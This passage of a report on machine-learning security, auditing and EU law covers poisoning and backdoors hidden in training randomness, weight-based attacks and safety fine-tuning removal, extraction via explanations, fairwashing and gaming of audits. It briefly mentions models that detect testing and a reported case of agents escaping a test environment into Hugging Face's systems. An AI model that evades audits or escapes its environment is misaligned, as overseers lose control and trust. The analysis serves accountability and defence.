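To recover the money, the bank has to rely on its contracts and on national law. (The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.) It will usually have to show where the poison entered. With hashes of the data and the model at each handover, it could narrow that down:

| What the records show | Where to look |
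|---|---|
| The poisoned records were already in the file the supplier delivered | The supplier, or whoever supplied it |
| The supplier's file was clean, but the trainer used a different one | The trainer |
| The data were clean, but repeating the training gives a different model | The trainer, after ruling out rounding differences |
| The trainer delivered a clean model, but the bank is running a different one | The bank's own systems |

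The supplier might say that hackers altered its file before delivery. Its contract with the bank would determine whether that excuses it. A contract that guarantees the origin of every record protects the bank far better than one that promises only reasonable care. The trainer could argue that nobody hired it to check the data, and the bank would then need a clause requiring those checks. Customers whom the classifier wrongly refused could have separate claims against the bank under data protection law.

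The bank has a much weaker case if the trainer hid the backdoor in the random numbers and nobody recorded how it drew them. Every hash would match, and repeating the training with the trainer's own numbers would reproduce the same model. The easiest protection is for the bank to help choose those numbers, which takes almost no effort but must happen before training starts.

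## Does openness help the defender or the attacker?

Most of what would help an investigator trace an attack on a model would also help someone plan one. Defenders usually lose little by publishing how a defence works. They lose more by publishing a model's parameters, because nobody can take them back once they are released. Some explanations of a model's decisions reveal almost as much as the parameters. But secrecy is also dangerous, because a company that controls everything outsiders see can fake its explanations and prepare for its audits.

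### Open design

Saltzer and Schroeder's principles include open design, the rule that the design of a security mechanism should not be secret. For example, everyone may know how a cipher works as long as the key stays private. The rule allows secret keys because they are short, easy to guard and easy to replace after a leak.

A model's parameters make a poor secret key because replacing them means retraining the model. Papernot argues that hiding them protects little, since an insider may leak the model or someone may recover it from a device that runs it. An attacker without the model can also practise on a substitute.

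Secrecy has some value to the defender, since attackers beat the MELON defence more often once they knew how it worked. But they usually beat it even when they didn't know, so a developer who kept it secret would still have had a bad defence, and fewer outsiders could have pointed out its flaws.

### Published weights

The case for keeping a model's parameters (its weights) private is stronger than Papernot's argument suggests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones, because they use a large number of queries to estimate a gradient that anyone with the weights could compute directly. In the digit-reading experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, an attacker with full access caused more than twice as many errors as one working from a second network.

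Someone with the weights can also retrain the model. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely removed a language model's safety training. The developer can't see this happening or close the user's account. OpenAI and Google could change the interfaces that leaked a model's last layer, but a developer can't change weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

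Open weights can also help attackers target closed models. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a white-box attack on an open model and trying the result on the closed models.

Openness also helps defenders. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that users can evaluate partly open models such as Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek for themselves. Much of the evidence on memorisation comes from open models whose training data researchers could search. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to a provider.

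However, one traditional argument for open-source software, that many readers will find the bugs, applies poorly to learned components. Nobody can find a fault by reading billions of parameters, and some backdoors would escape any feasible inspection. Publishing the training data and code would help readers more, but companies are becoming less willing to do that.

### What an explanation gives away

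A company can keep its weights private and still reveal them by explaining its decisions. One common kind of explanation is the gradient, which lists how quickly the output changes as each feature increases. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, point out that for a linear model the gradient is simply the list of weights:

$$f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla_x f(x) = w$$

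The two-feature detector from earlier, with the score $3x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 2$, has the gradient (3, 0.5) at every input. An attacker who submits (1, 1) receives those weights as the explanation, along with the score of 1.5, and works out that $b = 1.5 - 3.5 = -2$. That takes one query instead of three, and for 10,000 features it still takes one instead of 10,001. Explaining the probability $p$ instead of the score doesn't hide the weights. It shrinks the gradient by a factor of $p(1-p)$, which the attacker can calculate and divide out. At (1, 1), $p$ is about 0.82 and the factor is about 0.149.

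Milli and colleagues extended this to networks with one layer of $h$ hidden units, each of which outputs zero until its input becomes positive. The gradient is constant within each region of the input space and jumps where a unit switches on or off, and the jump reveals that unit's weights, apart from their sign. An attacker can find the jumps by repeatedly halving an interval on a random line, then settle the signs with further queries. If the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, the number of queries grows roughly like $h \log h$, regardless of the number of features. Without access to gradients, the number of queries grows at least in proportion to $h$ times the number of features.

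*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In an experiment by Milli and colleagues, a copy of a digit classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. Gradients don't always reduce the number of queries enough to make an attack practical. In another attack, on a classifier of small photographs, they reduced it from 20 million to 2.5 million.

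A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case that would have had a different outcome, such as the same loan application with a higher income. That case lies just across the model's decision boundary, so an attacker can use each explanation to locate part of the boundary. Oksuz and colleagues report that 1,000 queries for counterfactuals produced a copy of an income classifier that agreed with the original about 93% of the time. Other researchers used counterfactuals to recover decision trees exactly.

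Explanations can also reveal whose records were in the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick argue in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) that training pushes the decision boundary away from the training examples. Small changes to those examples then barely affect the prediction, so the numbers in the examples' gradient explanations tend to be small. Their attack flags a record as part of the training data if the variance of these numbers is below a threshold.

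The attack worked on shopping records with 600 features and hospital records with 6,170, where the models had overfitted. The shopping model was right about every training record but only 75% of new ones. The attack did no better than guessing on census and diabetes data, which had far fewer features and on which the models overfitted little, and it was ineffective on photographs. An attacker who could already calculate the model's loss gained nothing from the explanation. The leak therefore matters most when a service returns only a decision and an explanation.

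Another kind of explanation shows the training records that most influenced a decision, which reveals private data directly. Shokri and colleagues used these explanations to reconstruct almost the whole training set when the data had many features. Members of minority groups were at particular risk, because unusual records tend to influence more of the model's decisions.

The explanation may even reveal private data about the person who asked for it. SHAP, a popular explanation method, divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. In a linear model with independent features, the share for feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight, $x_i$ is its value for this person and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average. If an attacker knows that the weight is 3 and the average is 0.4, and finds a share of 1.2 in an applicant's letter,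 the applicant's private value must be 0.8. Oksuz and colleagues describe a similar attack on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM that recovers approximate private values from more complex models.

Companies can reduce these leaks. Oksuz and colleagues report in *DeepLeak* (2026) that the defences they tested cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while making explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. Turning explanations off does not always stop an attacker, who can sometimes build a substitute model and generate explanations from that instead.

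### Explanations that hide the real reason

LIME, another popular method, explains a decision by making many slightly altered copies of a case, running the model on them and fitting a simple linear model to the results. SHAP also relies on altered copies. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that these copies look different from real cases. They trained a detector to tell the two apart and built a classifier around it:

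$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ discriminates outright, for example by deciding entirely on race, and $\psi$ decides on a harmless feature. $f$ makes the decisions about real people, but the explanation mostly describes $\psi$. The table shows the results when $\psi$ uses one harmless feature.

| Data | Method | Explanations that no longer ranked the real reason first | Decisions on real cases that matched the biased classifier |
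|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | LIME | 100% | 100% |
| Criminal defendants | SHAP | 84% | 91% |
| Crime by community | LIME | 100% | 100% |
| Crime by community | SHAP | 100% | 75% |
| German loan applicants | LIME | 91% | 100% |
| German loan applicants | SHAP | 85% | 80% |

This is strong evidence against relying on LIME to find discrimination. But the classifier still treats real people differently by race, so an auditor who compared the outcomes of real cases would see the problem. Fooling SHAP changed up to a quarter of the decisions, and a classifier built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. Someone with access to the code would probably find the switch between $f$ and $\psi$.

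A dishonest company could instead leave its model unchanged and present a fairer-looking imitation as the explanation. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this practice in *Fairwashing*. The term covers any attempt to promote a false impression that a model respects ethical values. Their program searches for short lists of rules that closely imitate an unfair model but appear much fairer.

An imitation model can agree with the real one on most decisions and still hide a gap in approval rates between groups. Suppose a bank's model approves 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. An imitation that rejects 100 of the approved men, approves 100 of the rejected women, and otherwise copies the bank's model would approve 500 of each sex, yet it would agree with the real model on 90% of applicants.

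A company can sometimes mislead people without saying anything false. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that prefers one demographic group and tells a rejected applicant that doubling their income would have got them the loan. That may be true, but the bank doesn't mention that belonging to the preferred group might also have been enough.

### Companies that prepare for the audit

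Comparing real outcomes exposes a fake explanation only if the auditor sees the same outcomes as everyone else. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, point out that auditors currently must give notice, which lets a platform prepare different answers for them. They cite two projects at Meta in which outside scientists found discrepancies, one in the data Meta supplied and the other between how Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved before a study and during it. Neither discrepancy proves that Meta meant to deceive anyone.

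Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose testing the platform on cases where the auditor already knows the right answers. A platform that alters its answers to look fair will get more of these cases wrong. They prove that the check fails if the platform knows what the auditor will accept, because it can then choose answers that look both fair and honest. An auditor therefore gains nothing by running the check on a public dataset, which the platform can also see.

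Private data help auditors, but often not enough to stop a platform from hiding gaps between groups. In simulated audits with census records and celebrity photographs, a platform could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Increasing the audit from 100 cases to 5,000 removed the hidden gap in only one of four set-ups, where the task was easy enough for the auditor to set a strict limit on errors. The platform needs no special software, because it can use standard methods for repairing an unfair model to choose which answers to change.

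A company could also pass the audit honestly and change the model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much damage this could do if the company kept only the audited decisions the same. The gap between two groups' approval rates can rise by at least

$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

where $N$ is the number of decisions the company would like to reverse, $B$ is the number of cases the auditor checked, and $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group. Suppose a bank approves 500 of 1,000 applicants in each group. To favour one group as much as possible, it would approve that group's 500 rejected applicants and reject the other group's 500 successful ones, so $N$ is 1,000. If the auditor checked 200 cases, the gap can still rise from zero to 80 percentage points. The bound reaches zero only when the auditor checks 1,000 cases, half of the total.

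Few banks would do this, because they would lose money on bad loans. In experiments with ordinary models, the change was always smaller than the theoretical bound. Larger audits reduced the change but did not eliminate it, which is a good reason to repeat audits without warning.

Other researchers have tried to make cheating harder, in what *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) calls an arms race. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes methods that hide the auditor's questions among many others, or replace them with a cryptographic proof of fairness. It also considers an auditor who secretly works with the platform, whereas most earlier studies assumed auditors were honest. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues say cryptographic methods have not yet been adopted, partly because they intrude more on the platform's systems.

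### What can an auditor find out?

Auditors can ask to query a model, inspect its internals, or see the records of how the company built it. Each kind of access lets them answer different questions.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | That particular inputs cause failures, and how outcomes differ between groups | Whether other inputs cause failures, and whether customers get the same model |
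| Weights and internal values | How the model holds up against stronger attacks, and whether fine-tuning brings back harmful abilities | Where a fault came from, and whether someone has hidden a backdoor well |
| Training data, code and internal tests | Whether the data included poisoned, biased or copied material, and what the developer knew | How the finished model behaves, unless the auditor can also run it |

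In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should have at least query access, because it provides direct evidence about the system. They take the system's answers to reflect how it behaves in practice, but the work on manipulated audits shows that this holds only if the company can't tell the auditor from a customer. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful. They consider them insufficient, however, because queries can reveal failures but can't show that none remain.

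Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure what each kind of access is worth. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks:

- To estimate the gap between two groups' outcomes, extra queries helped most. They reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large, while access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs.
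- To catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input, internals were essential. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no decisions did no better than guessing. With all the internal layers, the probability of ranking a dishonest response above an honest one rose from 0.5 to about 0.7 on average.
- To detect lies by large language models, the same measure was 0.90 with 3,000 conversations but no internal layers, and 0.92 with only 100 conversations and one layer. With full access and the most data it reached 0.99, but fell to 0.67 on kinds of lies that the auditor had not trained on.

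A company that refuses to share internals could therefore sometimes compensate by allowing more queries. But the models in the first two tasks had only five input features, so the exact trade-offs probably don't apply to commercial systems. Goyal and colleagues mention that some models now detect when they are being tested, which could spoil an audit even if the company is honest.

In practice, auditors get much less access than these experiments assume. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators of the most advanced models rarely if ever receive training data, internals or even basic documentation, and that developers decide what to share. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could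 examine only seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

AI companies reasonably worry about leaks, but other industries have dealt with the same problem. Financial auditors, for example, sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues suggest letting AI auditors run their tests on the company's servers without copying the weights, or work in a secure room on site, as international nuclear inspectors do. They also argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

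### Testing without permission

Many outside testers have no testing agreement with the company and sign up as ordinary customers. The terms of use often forbid them to bypass safeguards or reverse-engineer the model, which a serious test may require. The company can close their accounts, and they may also risk prosecution under computer-misuse law.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a system that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. A tester who asks a chatbot forbidden questions is therefore probably safe from prosecution under that law. But the court left open whether a contract alone can put part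 of a system off limits.

Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. A company can still sue, and it isn't clear that testing for bias or harmful advice counts as security research. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 included no specific defence for researchers.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour in which AI companies would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and report their findings responsibly, and not to suspend those people's accounts. The second promise matters because a tester's prompts can look exactly like an attacker's. The main objection is that, for the same reason, an attacker could claim to be a researcher. Independent bodies could vet testers, which would also prevent companies from choosing their own critics. Even then, a company can't waive other people's rights,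 so a tester who extracted strangers' phone numbers might still face a claim from them.

### One flaw in many models

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the developer privately, allows a fixed time to fix it, often 90 days, and then publishes. This works well when the software has one developer, who can correct the faulty code. But a flaw in a language model may have no complete fix, and the same attack may work on models from several companies, as the extraction of books did.

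Reporting a shared flaw to only one company leaves the others exposed, but reporting it to all of them increases the chance of a leak. If ten companies each had an independent 2% chance of leaking the flaw early, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. Developers of open models also can't update copies that other people are running.

In 2025, Longpre and another group of colleagues called for standard flaw reports and a shared centre to pass them on to everyone affected. Before publishing the details of a flaw, the centre could tell the companies that need to act. If no fix is likely, it could warn users in general terms. It would also hold a valuable collection of working attacks, so it would need strong security.

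### Who should get which information?

The public should know how a defence works, how it performed in tests and what access the testers had. A good defence still works after publication, and Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what the auditor could see.

Experts disagree most about releasing model weights. Papernot's argument is convincing for a detector that already runs on customers' machines, where the weights would not stay secret for long anyway. Casper and colleagues worry that a leaked model could help people cause serious harm, a concern that is stronger for the most capable systems. It makes sense to let vetted outsiders test those systems before anyone decides whether to publish them, because a release cannot be undone.

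Someone refused a loan needs a reason they can act on or dispute, but not gradients or other people's records. The bank should keep the explanation as confidential as the application. The explanation should not count as proof of fairness, since only comparing real outcomes can show how the bank treats different groups.

Auditors need more access than the public does, including access to model internals and training records when the audit question depends on them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) rates technical material such as weights and logs as the greatest security risk to share, but warns that auditors cannot give assurance about the model itself without it. Letting them inspect this material in a secure room is a reasonable compromise. Information about how a company organises its work is far less risky to share, so auditors should get all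 of it.

The auditor, however, should keep its test cases secret from the company. Test cases resemble a cipher's key much more than the model's weights do, because the auditor can replace them after each use.

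## Which rights are at stake, and what protects them?

People affected by a learned component have legal rights to privacy, to equal treatment and to challenge decisions about them. Attacks can violate these rights, and so can some defences. Sometimes the component itself threatens a right, and the person attacking it is trying to protect that right.

### When is a model personal data?

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable person. People can ask for a copy of their data, have it erased or object to its use. A hospital's patient records are clearly personal data, but it is less clear whether a model trained on them is too. This matters if the hospital deletes the records but keeps selling the model.

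In *Algorithms that remember*, Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) argued that a leaky model probably counts as personal data under the GDPR. They compared it to pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each person's name and someone keeps the key separately. The GDPR treats such data as personal. A model resembles the coded records, and another dataset about the same people can serve as the key. In one attack they describe, researchers combined patients' demographic details with a model for choosing doses of a blood thinner to work out the patients' genetic markers. Reconstructing training data from a model in this way is called model inversion.

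Two earlier rulings by the EU's Court of Justice supported the argument. In one, the Court accepted that data can be personal even if someone else holds the information needed to identify people. In the other, it read "any information" broadly enough that a person's presence in a training set would count. But Veale and colleagues knew of no inversion attacks outside research. They also thought it arbitrary for people's rights to depend on a security flaw, since a model that leaks nothing can still profile people unfairly.

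Regulators disagreed about language models. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that these models store no personal data, because training keeps only statistical relationships between fragments of text. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a stricter view that December. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model's parameters can "absorb" personal data even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

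- Someone extracts personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model.
- Someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

Regulators must consider every method that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from a model, including direct access to the parameters if the model leaks. The risk also has to be insignificant for every person in the data. A model that has memorised one person's phone number and nothing about a million others does not count as anonymous. Average results on membership inference, like those for language models trained once on each text, therefore can't establish that a model is anonymous.

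The Court of Justice has since made the definition of personal data depend more on who holds the data. In September 2025, in a case about the EU's Single Resolution Board, it ruled that coded data can be personal for the organisation with the key but not for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. The ruling could help a company that buys a loan model and knows nothing else about the applicants. It probably helps a chatbot's owner much less, because the chatbot can output a person's name along with their phone number.

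The law may change again. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the GDPR and the AI Act, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. The original proposal would add a similar rule about recipients to the GDPR. The AI Act amendments became law in July 2026, but the GDPR amendments were apparently still pending in November 2026, when Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) presented a paper on what the package would change.

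Courts in copyright cases face much the same factual question. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), a Munich court held that a music model made by the company Suno contains copies of songs, because people can extract the originals. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music imperfectly. A British court had reached the opposite conclusion about an image model. The Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised it that training a language model involves copying, but that the questions about training in that case were hypothetical and therefore inadmissible. These copyright cases don't decide what counts as personal data, but a court that accepts that a model's parameters contain a song could presumably also accept that they contain a home address.

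### What happens to a model trained unlawfully?

The EDPB considered three situations in which a company had no legal basis for using the personal data it trained on:

| Situation | Effect on later use of the model |
|---|---|
| The model still contains personal data, and the same company uses it | The regulator decides case by case whether the later use is also unlawful |
| The model still contains personal data, and another company uses it | The regulator asks whether that company properly checked how the model was made |
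| The company made the model anonymous before anyone used it | The GDPR doesn't apply to the model itself, and the earlier violation shouldn't affect its use |

The third situation gives companies a strong reason to claim that a model is anonymous, since they could then keep using it. Regulators could still fine them for the training. In serious cases, a regulator can order a company to erase the model. In 2021, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models it had built from customers' pictures.

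The second situation matters most to a buyer. Veale and colleagues suggested that if models count as personal data, a company that receives one may have to publish where the data came from, because it can't contact everyone in the training set. Such notices would help outsiders follow models from one company to the next. The right to object is harder to apply. Read literally, it could let one person stop a company from using a model trained on millions of people's data, which Veale and colleagues thought would probably be disproportionate.

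### Erasing one person from a model

Deleting a person's record from a database is quick, but a trained model has no separate record to delete. The simplest way to remove a person's influence from a model is to delete their record from the training data and train the model again, which takes a lot of computation. Machine unlearning methods aim to get the same result with less computation.

In 2019 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the training data into separate parts, training a model on each and combining their answers. To erase a record, the developer retrains only the model that used it. With 20 equal parts, one deletion request means retraining on 5% of the data. But 20 requests spread at random would affect about 13 parts, so the method saves less retraining when many people ask at once. In the researchers' tests, it was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for a model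 of shopping records, but only 1.36 times as fast for ImageNet photographs. Developers also have to set up training this way from the start.

Most unlearning methods for large language models adjust the trained model until it stops giving the unwanted answers. These methods often hide information without removing it. Jakub Łucki and colleagues (2024) took a model that had "unlearned" hazardous knowledge and recovered most of that knowledge by fine-tuning the model on ten unrelated examples. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) stored unlearned models at lower numerical precision, as people often do to save memory. The models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% at the lower precision.

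An unlearning test can show that particular attacks failed to recover the data, but a better attack may still succeed. Anvith Thudi and colleagues (2021) showed that training with a record and training without it can lead to the same parameters, so the parameters alone can't prove that a company erased anything either. A regulator needs evidence of how the company trained the model, such as the proofs of training that researchers have developed to hold trainers accountable.

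A company can also leave the model unchanged and filter its answers, much as Google removes links from search results without changing its trained search model. Filtering may be all a person wants if a chatbot keeps repeating a false story about them. But it wouldn't make the model anonymous under the EDPB's test, because someone with the model's parameters could bypass the filter.

Even perfect erasure may do little for the person who asks for it. Veale and colleagues note that removing one record usually leaves a model's learned patterns almost unchanged, and they expect the right to erasure to be more useful to groups who act together. Erasure can also expose other people. When a team led by Nicholas Carlini removed the records most vulnerable to membership inference and retrained the model in 2022, some previously safe records became vulnerable.

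### Who pays for the defence?

A defence can protect people on average and still work badly for a minority. Differential privacy, for example, caps each example's influence on the model. A model often fits a small group poorly at first, so that group's examples would normally cause larger corrections, and the cap reduces these the most.

Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the data and each of its examples pushes the parameters four times as hard as a majority example. Without a cap on each example's push, the minority supplies about 17% of the total push. A cap equal to a majority example's push reduces that share to 5%, and the added noise can then obscure much of what remains.

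In experiments published in 2019, Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found that differential privacy reduced accuracy most for groups with few examples. A model that classified faces by gender was already less accurate for people with darker skin, and differential privacy widened the gap. Veale and colleagues had warned of a related problem with outliers. Hiding whether Bill Gates is in a dataset of people's wealth, for example, takes so much noise that the results become absurd. Some outliers are vulnerable people, who may need privacy most. Unusual records also tend to leak the most without differential privacy, so developers have to trade accuracy against the privacy of the people in those records.

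Defences against evasion can be uneven too. Han Xu and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier to resist adversarial examples and found that it became much worse at recognising cats than cars, even in unaltered pictures. Vedant Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied face classifiers and found that it took smaller changes to fool them on faces from some racial and gender groups than on faces from others.

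Average figures can hide such differences. If a face recognition system withstands 62% of attacks on a group that makes up 95% of its users, and 22% of attacks on everyone else, its average across users is still 60%. An impostor would be more likely to succeed by targeting someone in the smaller group. These experiments mostly used small models and research datasets, so a bank can't use them to work out how large its own gap is, but they are a good reason to measure it.

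EU equality law can cover such gaps. A neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Security is a legitimate aim, but a company might struggle to justify a defence if another one worked equally well and left a smaller gap.

To find the gap, the company may need data about people's ethnicity or health, which the GDPR generally restricts. A provision of the AI Act amendments in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* lets companies use such data in exceptional cases, when strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, but it doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

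### The right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed CK as unable to pay. When CK asked for the reasons, the agency disclosed a score that indicated very good credit. It said it had given certain demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that anything further was a trade secret.

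Under the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision affects them significantly. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, this applies if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The credit agency is then covered by the rule even though its client makes the final decision.

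In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The explanation must describe the procedure and principles that the company actually used, in terms the person can understand. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the agency to hand over its formula and a year of other people's scores. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step is a sufficient explanation. It suggested that the agency could explain how different personal data would have changed the result.

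This is a counterfactual explanation, which can help an attacker locate a model's decision boundary. One letter to one applicant poses little risk. The risk grows if someone can submit a thousand made-up applications, so a lender can reasonably limit how often it explains decisions to people who aren't real applicants.

A company can't refuse to give an explanation just by citing trade secrets or other people's privacy. If it believes an explanation would reveal protected information, it has to give that information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice found that an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR. A bank that feared an explanation would help fraudsters would probably have to do the same, though the case didn't involve that argument.

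The ruling also gives people some protection against false explanations. CK couldn't check whether the agency's account was true, but a court with access to the real calculation could. If the score that led to the refusal differed from the one CK received, the agency must explain the difference. The protection is limited because even a truthful explanation can hide discrimination, and this right doesn't let anyone compare other people's outcomes.

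### Assessing the effect on rights in advance

CK's right applied only after the refusal. Article 27 of the AI Act will require some organisations to consider people's rights before they start using a high-risk system. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text. The organisation must describe:

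- how, for how long and how often it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The organisation sends the results to the regulator and updates the assessment if circumstances change. It doesn't need the regulator's approval, and Article 27 doesn't require it to publish anything. The list of what the assessment must cover doesn't mention attacks. A careful bank would still cover them, for instance by recording whether its defence against evasion works equally well for all customers.

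The July amendments postponed this duty, like the Act's security requirements, to 2 December 2027. The official text on EUR-Lex exempts systems already in use on that date until someone significantly changes their design, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030. A bank that installs a loan classifier in November 2027 could therefore avoid the assessment for years. It would still have a similar duty under the GDPR, which already requires an assessment for risky uses of personal data.

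### When the attack protects the right

All of these protections treat the attacker as the threat, an assumption that Albert, Penney and colleagues question in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). They write that a face recognition system can't determine whether a masked person is "a protester or a bank robber". Security engineers call both of them attackers, and a defence that stops one also stops the other.

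Albert and colleagues give examples of attacks that serve good purposes. Someone could use membership inference to find out whether a face recognition company had trained on their photograph, and sue. A photographer could alter pictures of a protest so that software can't identify the people in them. A researcher could reconstruct a lender's model to check whether it takes account of race. A defence against any of these attacks would also protect the company or the state from scrutiny.

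The first example is weaker than it looks. Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that membership inference can't prove that a model was trained on someone's data, because nobody can reliably measure how often the test gives a false positive. A positive result might justify further investigation, but a court should hesitate to rely on it alone.

Albert and colleagues also describe a possible arms race. Protesters wear masks, so the state adopts software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters turn to specially patterned clothes and glasses, and the state makes its software more robust. Eventually it identifies people by their irises or the way they walk instead, which is harder to hide. Albert and colleagues admit that this may seem far-fetched, but the first step happened within a year, because of the coronavirus pandemic rather than protests. In July 2020, NIST reported that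 even the best face recognition programs often failed on masked faces, and developers soon submitted new ones that did considerably better.

### Do the protective tools work?

In 2020 Shawn Shan and colleagues released Fawkes, a program that makes small changes to people's photographs before they post them. If a company collects the altered photographs and trains a face recognition system on them, the system learns a false version of each face and fails to recognise the person in unaltered pictures. Shan and colleagues reported that this worked more than 95% of the time.

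Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2021) explained why the protection doesn't last. Once people post their photographs, they can't change the copies that others have collected, but the company can wait for better software and try again. It can also download Fawkes and train its system on altered pictures. The disadvantage of committing first usually falls on the defender, but here it falls on the person trying to hide.

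Evading a camera in the street is different, because the disguise has to fool only the system running that day, unless the police keep the video and search it years later with a better one. In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterned glasses frames that fooled face recognition systems, but they designed the frames using knowledge of the models. A protester seldom has that knowledge and can't test the disguise safely.

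Artists have similar tools, also from Shan's team. Glaze alters an artwork slightly so that a model trained on it learns a different style. In the team's 2023 tests, it prevented imitation more than 92% of the time, and more than 85% of the time against people who tried to bypass it. But Robert Hönig and colleagues (2024) found that simple, widely available methods could remove the protection added by Glaze and competing tools. One such method was to add noise to a picture and then enlarge it with ordinary software. Someone determined to copy a particular artist can easily do this.

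Nightshade goes further and poisons the model. A picture it has altered might look like a dog to a person but train a model to produce cats for the word "dog". Fewer than 100 such pictures were enough to make Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image generator, produce the wrong images for one word. In 2025 Hanna Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, a program that detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy and could remove the changes.

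Nightshade can still help artists when its poisoning is detected, because a developer who finds poisoned pictures may leave them out of the training data, which is what many artists want. The tool can work as a deterrent as long as cleaning a picture takes more effort than skipping it. LightShed makes cleaning easier, so the deterrent may now be fairly weak.

### The same tools serve criminals

The obvious objection is that people who publish these tools can't control who uses them. A bank robber can wear the same glasses as a protester to evade face recognition. A fraudster can reconstruct a lender's model as easily as a researcher can, and an insurer could use membership inference to learn who took part in a study of a disease.

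This objection is stronger for some tools than for others. A robber can already hide his face with a balaclava, so patterned glasses add little, and it is hard to see what a criminal would gain from Glaze. A method for copying a lender's model could help a fraudster much more. Giving vetted auditors access to the model makes more sense than leaving it easy to copy.

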